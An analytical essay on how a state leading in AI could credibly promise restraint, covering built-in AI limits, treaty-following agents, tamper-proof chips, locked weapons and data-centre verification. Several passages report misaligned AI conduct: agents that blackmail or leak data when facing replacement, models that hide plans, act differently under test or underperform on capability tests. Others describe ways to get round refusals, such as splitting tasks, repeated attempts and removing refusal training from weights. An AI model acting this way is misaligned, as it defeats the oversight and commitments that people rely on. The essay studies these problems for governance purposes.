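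A could not safely copy the trigger, however. Under Resolution 2231, a participant needed only to believe that another had broken the deal, and no court had to agree. If B had the same power over half of A's data centres, it could use a false complaint to cripple A just as A was about to overtake B. A would want a neutral body to examine the evidence first, but if A became dominant, it could put pressure on that body.

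## Limits built into AI systems, chips and weapons

A deposit or an automatic penalty leaves a dominant state, A, able to exploit its advantage and relies on someone or something to penalize it afterwards. A foreclosure guarantee would instead make exploitation impossible or very hard. Patell and Guest suggest that A could build such limits into its AI models, the chips that run them, or the weapons the models help to design.

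A penalty fails if A's government values dominance more than what it would lose, while a limit fails if A can break it or get around it. In the earlier example of an uncertain future government, B saw a 40 per cent chance that an aggressive government would be in power. A limit with a 75 per cent chance of holding against such a government would reduce the chance of exploitation to 10 per cent, the most B can accept. If B were certain that A was aggressive, the limit would need a 90 per cent chance of holding.

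A more ambitious government would probably try harder to break the limit, so B has to judge how well the limit would withstand a determined attack. The attacker would also be stronger than anyone today. Economic growth makes a fixed penalty easier to bear, and powerful AI might help A find flaws in a lock that engineers designed before such AI existed.

### What an AI can do and what it will agree to do

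Patell and Guest distinguish limits on an AI's capabilities from limits on its propensities. If A limited its AI's capabilities, the AI would be unable to design a weapon that could disarm B, even on the president's orders. If A limited the AI's propensities instead, the AI would be able to design such a weapon but would refuse to.

Dangerous capabilities are difficult to remove because they may develop as by-products of general ones. An AI that had learned nothing about weapons could still do research that led to them. Better ocean sensors, for example, would help climate scientists but might also reveal the positions of B's nuclear submarines, and A's engineers could adapt them without further help from the AI. A limit broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science. If AI research were worth 40 to a restrained A, losing more than a quarter of it would be worse for A than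 war.

Refusals would preserve more of the science, but A's government could try to get around them by dividing a weapons project into tasks that seemed harmless separately, or by asking repeatedly. If an AI refused 99 per cent of forbidden requests and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. A weapons project would need many useful answers, but a government could make a very large number of attempts.

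The government could also retrain the AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. Companies can protect a model from criminals by keeping the weights secret, but that doesn't help B, because the state B fears either holds the weights or can demand them.

### Respect for sovereignty as a rule for AI

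A model specification, sometimes called a constitution, sets out how a developer intends an AI to behave, and the developer trains the AI to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other states' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The government could also publish any change to the rule, restrict access to versions of the AI without it, and audit the removal of such safeguards.

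These measures would send a modest signal even if officials could get around the rule, because evading it would take extra steps and could damage the country's reputation. To make exploitation impossible, the rule would have to cover every highly capable American AI, including military and secret ones, and hold even when the government wanted it to fail.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose a similar limit for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. A state's agents would generally follow its instructions but would refuse any action that breached a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or acting on a plan, an agent could go through these steps:

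1. It looks for provisions of the treaty that the goal or plan might breach.
2. It works through the plausible interpretations of those provisions.
3. If the text is unclear and the treaty allows it, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of an agreed arbitration body.
4. It estimates the probability of a breach, and refuses if this exceeds the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.

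Fully analysing every action would take a lot of resources, so agents might reuse earlier analyses and reserve new ones for doubtful cases. Small risks also accumulate. An agent that accepted a 5 per cent risk of a breach at each of ten independent steps would run about a 40 per cent risk of at least one breach.

One argument for the proposal is that a state that automated its army and intelligence services would lose an informal check on aggression, which treaty-following agents might partly restore. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and officials and soldiers may refuse, leak the plan to the press, or worry about later prosecution. An AI agent loyal only to its government would have little reason to do any of these. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did.

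A lack of legal skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international contest for law students. The entries received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the proposal assumes an AI can reflect on the law and then decide to refuse.

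An agent might instead favour its own side. Training that rewards answers people like tends to make AI models agree with their users, so an agent could stretch the treaty's meaning or assume unlikely facts to excuse its government. Its written reasoning might not reveal this. In experiments by the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis, AI models correctly described how to identify customary international law but had not used that method to reach their answers. Other researchers found that penalising models for openly planning to misbehave can teach them to hide the plan.

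Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test an agent until both accept its judgements, without considering how it reasons. This would be reasonable for a fishing treaty, where the agent will later face cases much like those in the tests. But no test can fully recreate a situation in which A could subjugate B at little risk, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

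A could also deceive an agent that applied the treaty perfectly. The UN Charter allows self-defence, so an agent might approve a strike if A gave it false reports that B had attacked. If the treaty covered only some of A's agents, A could pass the forbidden work to another department. B could rely on treaty-following agents only if it believed that they were sincere, that A could not retrain or replace them, and that they would have accurate information in a crisis.

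### How reliably training shapes behaviour

Developers can train an AI to follow a specification, but they cannot yet be sure that it will. Patell and Guest describe getting an AI to refuse reliably as an unsolved technical problem, since users have often got AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their company's aims, often despite direct orders not to.

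Good results on a published set of questions about sovereignty might not be enough to reassure a rival about American AI. A developer that trained its model on similar questions might get an excellent score without making the model any more likely to refuse a real order to attack. The developer might do this without intending to mislead anyone.

Training can fall short in these ways even when the developer wants it to work. A government that planned to exploit its advantage would want the sovereignty rule to work in tests and fail afterwards, and B would have to distinguish that deliberate failure from the imperfect results of honest training.

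### Chips that enforce rules

Retraining would be harder if A could run its best models only on chips that blocked retraining. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions passing between them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

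The processors could issue signed receipts for the computing that each chip contributed to a model. A could add up the receipts to show that it had trained the model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the model worked. The processors could also stop a training run that exceeded the agreed amount, or encrypt a model so that it ran only on chips with the same restrictions. A could not then move the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards.

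The owner of the chips could set these rules, or a group of states could require that its members jointly approve any change. Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, in which the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it early. If A also promised to renew the rule three months before it expired, a missed renewal would give B three months' warning.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider two kinds of promise that A might make. A could agree not to get far ahead of other states in AI, or it could develop AI freely but guarantee their sovereignty, in particular by not undermining their nuclear deterrents. The sovereignty guarantee would let A keep most of the benefits of its lead, but it would be very hard to check. A treaty could restrict foreseeable threats, such as advanced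 missile defences, even without special chips. But it couldn't list unforeseen threats, so B would have to monitor A's whole research system to rule them out over the long term.

The guarantee processor cannot close this gap, because it can check a computation but not what people later do with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Chips could also stop training if a model scored too highly on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might train the model to do badly on the test. The chips are therefore better suited to limiting how much computing A uses than to ensuring that A uses it peacefully.

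A state that can make chips can abandon the scheme by making unrestricted ones. If every new chip were unrestricted and production followed the growth rate assumed earlier for replacing seized chips, the new chips would match the restricted stock in about seven months. B would have that long to respond if it noticed at once.

Petrie and colleagues argue that an agreement based on such chips could still be stable. In their model, it holds if rivals detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. At these limits, cheating is worth about as much as complying. If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0, cheating is worth about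 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01.

Cheating would be worth about 2 to a government that valued dominance three times as highly as the balance of power. The argument for stability therefore applies to states that moderately want dominance, whereas B mainly fears a state that wants it badly.

The technology was still at an early stage in 2025. Petrie and colleagues thought a highly secure version could take several years to develop, and Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called the devices "conceptual" and recommended developing simpler mechanisms alongside them, such as chips that need a licence to keep working. Ammann and Dalrymple, two of the proposal's designers, acknowledge in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that existing AI technology cannot provide trustworthy verification that also protects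 privacy.

Some of the components already exist. Certain AI chips offer "confidential computing", which uses encryption to protect data while the chip processes it. Researchers have used this in a prototype that tests a model without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding hardware to existing chips or changing their software, which might be quicker than designing new chips.

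Commercial demand may also help, since AI companies want to protect their models from theft. Petrie and colleagues also expected the security requirements in the US export rule on overseas computing power to create demand, but the Trump administration has since rescinded that rule.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a cheaper approach that records traffic on a data centre's network and doesn't need chips that both sides trust. These records could help B detect a breach but would not stop A from committing one. B could rely on the chips themselves to stop A only if it trusted that they had no backdoors, that A's future AI could not defeat the enclosures, and that A had few powerful chips outside the scheme.

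### Weapons that can only defend

Even if A's AI helped to invent new weapons, A could limit its own ability to use them. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, an idea from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler argued that defence had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack, but that technology might change this. An active shield would have a lock that released the weapon only when sensors detected an attack on A. Automatic degradation, by contrast, punishes A after it has attacked.

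An imperfect lock could still deter A. Suppose that A's attempt to exploit its advantage succeeds with probability k, and that failure leads to a war in which A loses 10. An aggressive A, which values dominance at 50, then expects 50k − 10(1 − k) from trying. This is positive only if k is above one sixth, so a lock that made the attempt fail more than five times in six would deter it. A government that valued dominance at 150 would have a threshold of one sixteenth, so it would still try at a one in ten chance of success.

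Drawing on work by Garfinkel (2024), Patell and Guest set several conditions for active shields. B must be confident that the weapons contain the locks and that A can neither remove them nor secretly build weapons without them. Shields must also make up a large enough part of A's arsenal that the remaining weapons would not be enough for conquest. Aarne and Petrie note that if the lock is on a chip, A might replace the chip once a war began. They don't know how B could check for this without learning too much about the weapon.

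A weapon that fires only in defence could still help A conquer B. Suppose A attacks with a few ordinary missiles and B retaliates. A's locked missile defence would correctly detect B's missiles and shoot them down, which could make the attack safe for A. B would therefore need limits on how strong A's defences were, as well as on when they could fire.

Both states would also have reasons to deceive the sensors. A might fake an attack on itself to release its weapons, while B might hide a real attack so that A's weapons stayed locked. If B thought it could hide an attack, it would expect to lose less from a war. In the standard example, if that expected loss fell from 10 to 4, B would have to be 96 per cent sure of A's restraint, rather than 90 per cent, before it waited. A shield that B could fool might therefore make a preventive attack more likely. The two governments would also find it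 difficult to agree on the sensors, because each would prefer criteria that it secretly knew how to defeat.

States already use simpler locks called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without an authorisation code. These show that states can build dependable locks into weapons, but they restrain individual officers, not the government that controls the codes. To reassure B, A would have to give control of part of the code to someone outside its government, who could then also stop A from defending itself.

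Geofencing limits where a weapon works. Patell and Guest give the example of a long-range missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. The lock depends only on the missile's own position, which is easier to determine than who started a war, so it may be harder to defeat with false data and easier to agree on. But A could not use a missile that is disabled in B's airspace to retaliate against B. A might accept this for new AI-designed weapons if it could keep its existing nuclear deterrent.

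Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. But A has one reason of its own to want dependable limits on them. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. Civilian leaders might welcome limits that prevented a few officials from seizing that control, but these would protect B only if they also constrained the leaders themselves.

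### Successor systems and the ability to correct mistakes

A limit on one AI system does not automatically apply to the next. AI already helps develop its own successors, so a system that refused to attack B might still help build one that would. Patell and Guest consider designing each system to help only with successors that have the same limit and the same requirement to pass it on. They think this would be extremely difficult.

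Even a small risk of failure in each generation would add up. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the limit intact, the limit would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. A 90 per cent chance would require about 99 per cent reliability at each step. Inspecting every generation would help if the inspectors could find and repair failures before the next one, but faster AI development would leave them less time. A's engineers might also build an unrestricted system without the AI's help.

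A limit that nobody could remove would create another danger. Safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct or shut down an AI, because its training may have given it the wrong goals. The ability to change its AI's goals would also let A delete the respect for B's sovereignty, but without that ability, any mistake in the original rule would be permanent. For example, an AI might interpret respect for sovereignty as forbidding it to help defend an ally. Patell and Guest also warn that the technology for making good principles permanent could make malicious ones permanent too.

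The same dilemma applies to chips. Petrie and colleagues considered a permanent layer of software that would restrict all later changes to a chip's rules, but they thought it would be hard to get right the first time. Engineers could not repair a flaw in the permanent layer. If engineers could update everything, whoever controlled the updates could also weaken the rules.

Joint control would partly solve this problem. Any change that loosened the limit would need approval from both A and B, but A alone could tighten the limit or shut the AI down. A could then stop a dangerous system at once without weakening the restraint, because a system that is switched off cannot help A exploit its advantage. However, B could still block a genuine repair or demand concessions for approving it. Setting an expiry date for the rule would reduce that risk, but B would need the rule to last until it had caught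 up or found another way to protect itself.

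## Checking what a state has and what it has promised

A penalty deters A from exploiting its advantage only if somebody would notice the breach, and a limit built into A's AI protects B only if B would notice its removal. B therefore needs ways to check what AI systems A has and what A does with them, which specialists call verification. Most research on verification concerns treaties to regulate AI development, but much of it also applies to promises of restraint.

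### Declared and undeclared systems

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which A lists its large AI data centres and describes what it does in them. B then needs to be confident of two claims: that the declared activities are as A describes them and comply with the agreement, and that there are no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split each claim in two, which gives inspectors four questions:

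- Did A train and run its declared models in the way it described?
- Do those models have the properties that the agreement requires?
- Does A use its declared data centres for anything else?
- Does A have other data centres that it has not declared?

A state that cheats will choose the kind of violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 per cent of those in hidden data centres, their chance of catching A is about 30 per cent. If B would attack whenever it caught A in time, it would have to catch at least five in six violations to deter an aggressive A in the standard example. An imperfect lock on A's weapons would have to stop the same proportion of attempts.

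The second claim is harder to check because it is negative. As Harack and colleagues point out, A can easily prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but it cannot prove in the same way that it lacks one. Even if A opened a hundred buildings to inspectors, it could still have a secret data centre in another. B can only put an upper bound on the size of a hidden project. This is easier for chips than for algorithms or data, because the world's stock of chips is finite and A cannot be secretly using any chip that inspectors have accounted for.

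*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much of the world's stock of leading AI chips is unaccounted for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be only 0.5 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only large, visible sites and gives the location of just 15 per cent of the chips.

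Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI requires less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to become infeasible. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal their existence.

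New chips are much easier to track than old ones because chip designers depend on so few suppliers. These include TSMC, three producers of high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that A had hidden before the agreement began. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a hidden stock equal to 5 per cent of that capacity would make up only about 1.5 per cent a year later, although better algorithms would let A do more with it.

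### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle answer all four questions, so each would back up the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that each chip processes | Any activity, if A has defeated the features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Encrypted data and data that bypasses the tap |
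| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Activity within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Projects with a small and loyal staff |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips in their answers | Violations by people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked systems and informants' reports | Projects with good counter-intelligence |

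Security features in the chips offer the most complete view of what the chips do. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed record of everything the chip did. But such features have often failed. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One of the states may also distrust the company that designed the chips.

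Network taps and sensors are separate devices that both sides could inspect and add to existing data centres. They are simpler than AI chips, so they are easier to secure. However, inspectors have to infer from the outside what a chip is doing, so small violations could go unnoticed. To keep the margin of error low, they might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

The other three layers rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. With 30 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 26 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken these layers just as AI became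 more powerful. Some people would still have to run the organisation and maintain the data centres.

People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. A would need engineers to design a secret flaw into a chip and factory staff to put it into production, and any of them might reveal it.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues think states could, at short notice, introduce the three layers that rely on people, though it is uncertain how reliable those layers would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly considers human sources usable within a year. A could probably get around the technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

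Harack and colleagues estimate roughly how long the technical methods would take. Separate devices might take as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then produce enough to be a meaningful share of the total. In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Rules for AI-enabled weapons, which B fears most, would remain hard to verify even then.

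Their neutral data centre would need to confirm that A had submitted its real records. As A's computers run, their hardware would turn the data into short codes called cryptographic commitments. A code reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if A later changed the data. The data centre could therefore check A's records against the codes before running B's tests.

A simpler version could use the confidential computing features in existing chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks these are probably good enough for commercial models, citing a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But the features were not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China, and Harack would not rely on them to protect state secrets.

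Researchers made some technical progress in 2026, mostly on monitoring data centres that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a statistical test for detecting AI training from a site's electricity use. During a long training run, the test detects most evasion attempts within a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare it with A's declarations. The device exists only as a schematic design, and an earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), explicitly excludes the problem of undeclared computing power.

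Network taps also work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that proposals for AI treaties depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough. Harack and colleagues expect full verification to need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps several. If A might gain a decisive advantage in two years, the two states would have to start building the equipment well before they agreed on what to promise.

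### Inspecting one data centre

Suppose state A declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and says it trains medical models there. A site of this size draws about 130 megawatts.

Inspectors begin by checking the identifiers of a random sample of chips and comparing the site's electricity use with what the declared work should use. If this comparison is accurate to within 5 per cent, A could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips without causing a clear discrepancy. Over a year, those chips could do as much computing as the whole site does in 18 days. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips working for several months as large-scale use, so the margin of error alone could hide a project their scheme is meant to detect.

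To check what the other chips did, inspectors take copies of the model saved at different points in training and rerun some of the segments between them. If A has falsified 2 per cent of the segments, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified segment. The inspectors may still miss it, because A might be able to forge records that match the results of the rerun. Researchers have proposed additional tests for such forgeries but have not fully solved the problem.

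The inspectors then test whether the model has the properties the agreement requires. Even if the model passes, and every chip in the building did what A said, A might have another 100,000 chips elsewhere. It could spread them over 14 sites of just over 9 megawatts each, which are too small for satellites to detect reliably. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that a developer could split training among many sites with little loss of efficiency.

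A search for unexplained electricity use might find these sites, but A could generate its own power with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Chips are becoming about 1.6 times as efficient each year. At that rate, computation that uses 130 megawatts today would need about 51 megawatts in two years and 12 in five, so a single site could eventually be almost small enough for the satellites to miss.

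### What inspectors might learn

Even if these methods worked perfectly, A might still refuse to allow them. Inspectors who can confirm that a military data centre is following the rules may also learn how to copy its technology or where to strike it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

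In their model, an agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using what it learned in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If inspections revealed only whether the other state was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors go wherever they needed to. When inspections also reveal military secrets, there may be no level of access that meets both requirements. The inspected state's promise of restraint would then fail because the inspecting state could not credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors learned.

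In the standard example, suppose B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage, thinks an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this, and is 82 per cent confident that A would show restraint. The chance that an attack would save B from exploitation is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so B waits. Inspections then raise B's confidence to 88 per cent, but they also show B where A's essential equipment is, which raises the attack's chance of success to 90 per cent. The chance that an attack would save B is now 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, so B attacks even though it trusts A more than before.

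Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical settings, including Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not be sure the programmes had stopped, and invaded in 2003.

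Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and they accepted inspections only in the few cases where these seemed unlikely to reveal much else. The three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the trade-off was evidently not a minor problem. But it may not have been decisive every time, since governments also had domestic reasons to reject agreements.

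AI seems hard to verify because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that outside monitoring alone cannot reliably verify rules about AI. The neutral data centre they propose would reduce the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets, because its computers could run an agreed test and then erase the data, whereas a human inspector would remember other things they saw.

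Locations would remain sensitive. This may matter little for large civilian sites, which B can probably already see from space. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A military might be less willing to reveal all its AI chips if it expected B to bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check data centres built into shipping containers, which A would then move to secret locations while sealed equipment kept monitoring them. B would have to trust that equipment without being able to visit it.

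### What capability tests can establish

A test that finds a dangerous ability proves that the model has it, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The testers may not have thought to look for the ability, or may not have found the instructions that bring it out. A model can also gain abilities after a test through further training, new tools or cooperation with other models. Baker and colleagues describe existing tests of both dangers and safeguards as limited.

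Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model could help locate nuclear submarines, and a test would reveal this ability 70 per cent of the time if the model had it. If the test finds nothing, B should lower its estimate to about 11 per cent. If the model can recognise the test and hide its ability, so that the test would reveal it only 20 per cent of the time, the same result should lower B's estimate only to about 26 per cent.

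Harack recommends keeping some test questions secret, so that A cannot train the model to do badly on them. This does not help if the model recognises on its own that it is being tested. Even an honest developer may be unable to predict what its systems will do, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

B might therefore rely more on how A made a model than on how the model performs in tests. Harack and colleagues favour rules about how AI is made over rules about how it is used, partly because inspectors can count chips and measure computing power. But computing power is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and a worse one as algorithms improve. Rules about large-scale computing could also miss important uses of a finished model. A government might need thousands of chips for months to train a powerful AI, but far fewer chips to have it plan an attack.

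Capability tests also reveal little about whether A would keep a promise of restraint, since A could have strong AI and still keep it. B mainly learns from a test how likely A is to gain a decisive advantage, not whether A would exploit it. An honest report that A was close to a breakthrough might even provoke an attack, unless A's commitments were already in place.

Checking can support a built-in limit more directly. If A's models have a rule to respect other states' sovereignty, inspectors could confirm that the models running in A's declared data centres are the ones that passed the tests. This would show that the present government had not yet removed the rule, but not that a future government would keep it.

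### Detecting a breach in time

Even reliable detection helps B only if B can still respond. Nuclear inspectors use the idea of "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon once it decided to. The shorter this time, the more often they have to inspect.

Suppose A would need nine months to train an unrestricted AI and gain a decisive advantage with it, and B would need three months to confirm a violation and respond. Inspectors then have six months to detect a violation. To catch five violations in six, they need about a 26 per cent chance of detection each month. If faster AI research cut A's nine months to four, inspectors would have only one month and would need an 83 per cent chance of detecting the violation in that month. If it cut the time to three months or less, inspections would not help B.

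Different commitments require B to notice different things. With a deposit, B has to know that the assets are still in place and valuable to A. The holder also has to recognise a breach, but by then A is already dominant. With a built-in limit, B has to notice when A removes the limit or builds a system without it. These changes are harder to see but could give an earlier warning. An agreement could combine the two by making A forfeit part of the deposit as soon as inspectors found an unrestricted system.

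The first signs of a violation would probably be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in stages. The inspectors could ask A for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, and then require A to pause some of its data centres or accept a partial penalty. This would protect A from punishment for a faulty sensor, but every stage would use up some of the time B has left. A could stall by answering each question slowly while its work continued.

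The two states could avoid this by agreeing that a disputed data centre must shut down until inspectors settle the matter. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point, and inspectors could easily confirm that the chips were off. If a dispute shut A's site for two months, A would lose that much work even if it had done nothing wrong, so it would want limits on how often B could demand a shutdown. A shutdown would also not stop work at a site that B had not found.

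## Political obstacles

A penalty deters an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much as it would gain from dominance, and few governments would put that much at stake to avert a war they consider unlikely. Patell and Guest see this dilemma in choosing the size of a deposit, since one large enough to deter an aggressor may be politically impossible.

Even a restrained government in state A must consider the risk of being penalised by mistake. Suppose it puts that risk at 2 per cent. In the standard example, a penalty of 50 then carries an expected loss of 1, while avoiding a war is worth 10. The government should therefore accept the penalty only if it thinks the chance of attack would otherwise be at least 10 per cent. If it puts that chance at 3 per cent, it will accept a penalty of at most 15, far below the 50 needed to deter an aggressor. An aggressive government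 would also be giving up its hope of dominance, so it would accept a penalty of 50 only if it thought an attack at least 85 per cent likely.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to deposits, locked weapons or automatic penalties, because these would fundamentally limit its sovereignty. They also think it far from obvious that it should agree. They describe such measures as options for a time when preventive war is a serious risk, but by then it might be too late to build the equipment to verify them.

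### Restraint as a concession

Some politicians would object to reassuring a rival at all. Patell and Guest reply that A would reassure its rival, B, to protect itself from a preventive war. A only has to decide that keeping the option to subjugate B is not worth the risk of such a war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

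This reply does not remove the worry that concessions invite further demands. A restrained government that feared a 50 per cent chance of attack would give up anything worth up to 5 to remove the danger, and B could ask for a disputed island as easily as for a pledge. Patell and Guest list this as an open problem and suggest that researchers look for mechanisms that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A lock that disables missiles in B's airspace would meet that test, but a deposit would not, because the two states could attach any conditions to its return.

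Other opponents of concessions think that safety depends on a large American lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail," part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that authoritarian states could use superintelligence to conquer the world. He adds that a close race would force every developer to abandon caution, so democratic countries need a healthy lead. A government could accept this argument and still promise not to exploit its lead. But it would have reason to reject any commitment that might shrink that lead, such as keeping a third of its chips abroad or letting in inspectors who might learn its secrets.

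### Measures the United States could take soon

Patell and Guest also propose domestic measures that need no new technology and no agreement with a rival. Most of them are weak tied-hands signals:

| Measure | Main kind of cost | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Sunk cost, if the appointment is unpopular | Dismiss or bypass them |
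| Rules for the government's own use of AI | Small tied-hands cost, plus instalments for audits | Exempt secret projects or rewrite the rules |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Tied hands | Deny that a weapon came from AI |
| Congressional control of first strikes | Tied hands | Argue that the strike is not a war |
| Earlier notice of covert action | Tied hands | Use the exceptions for secrecy |

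Appointments mainly provide information. Appointing an official who has defended other countries' sovereignty for decades is some evidence of a government's aims, although foreign governments may not know the official's record. An aggressive president could also appoint such people to hide their own intentions and replace them after a breakthrough. Such appointments would matter more in posts with authority over new weapons, where an official could at least delay an attack or resign in protest.

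Spending on research to make AI models follow their specifications is similarly weak evidence. It is a sunk or instalment cost, but Patell and Guest note that developers and governments want obedient models anyway. A rival could reasonably treat such spending as ordinary product development unless the government had also publicly promised restraint.

New weapons designed with AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Defense Department's arrangements for its most closely guarded secrets. The Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only a few leading members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees are told about them. The department could bar such waivers for AI-derived weapons and declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. Congress could also forbid the waivers by law, so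 that a later secretary could not restore them alone.

Controls on first strikes are harder to tighten. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often used "limited" force on their own authority. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president has to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting such an operation and normally end it within 60 days. An AI-enabled strike that disarmed B within a few hours would be over before the report was due.

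Presidents have also interpreted the rules narrowly. Government lawyers argued that American air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme needed no approval from Congress, and partly justified them as defending another country. A future president could describe subjugating B as defending an ally.

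Bills to reform the law in 2014, 2021 and 2023 all failed. The 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a quick attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. A better rule would apply to any use of force intended to prevent a foreign state from retaliating, whether people or machines carried it out.

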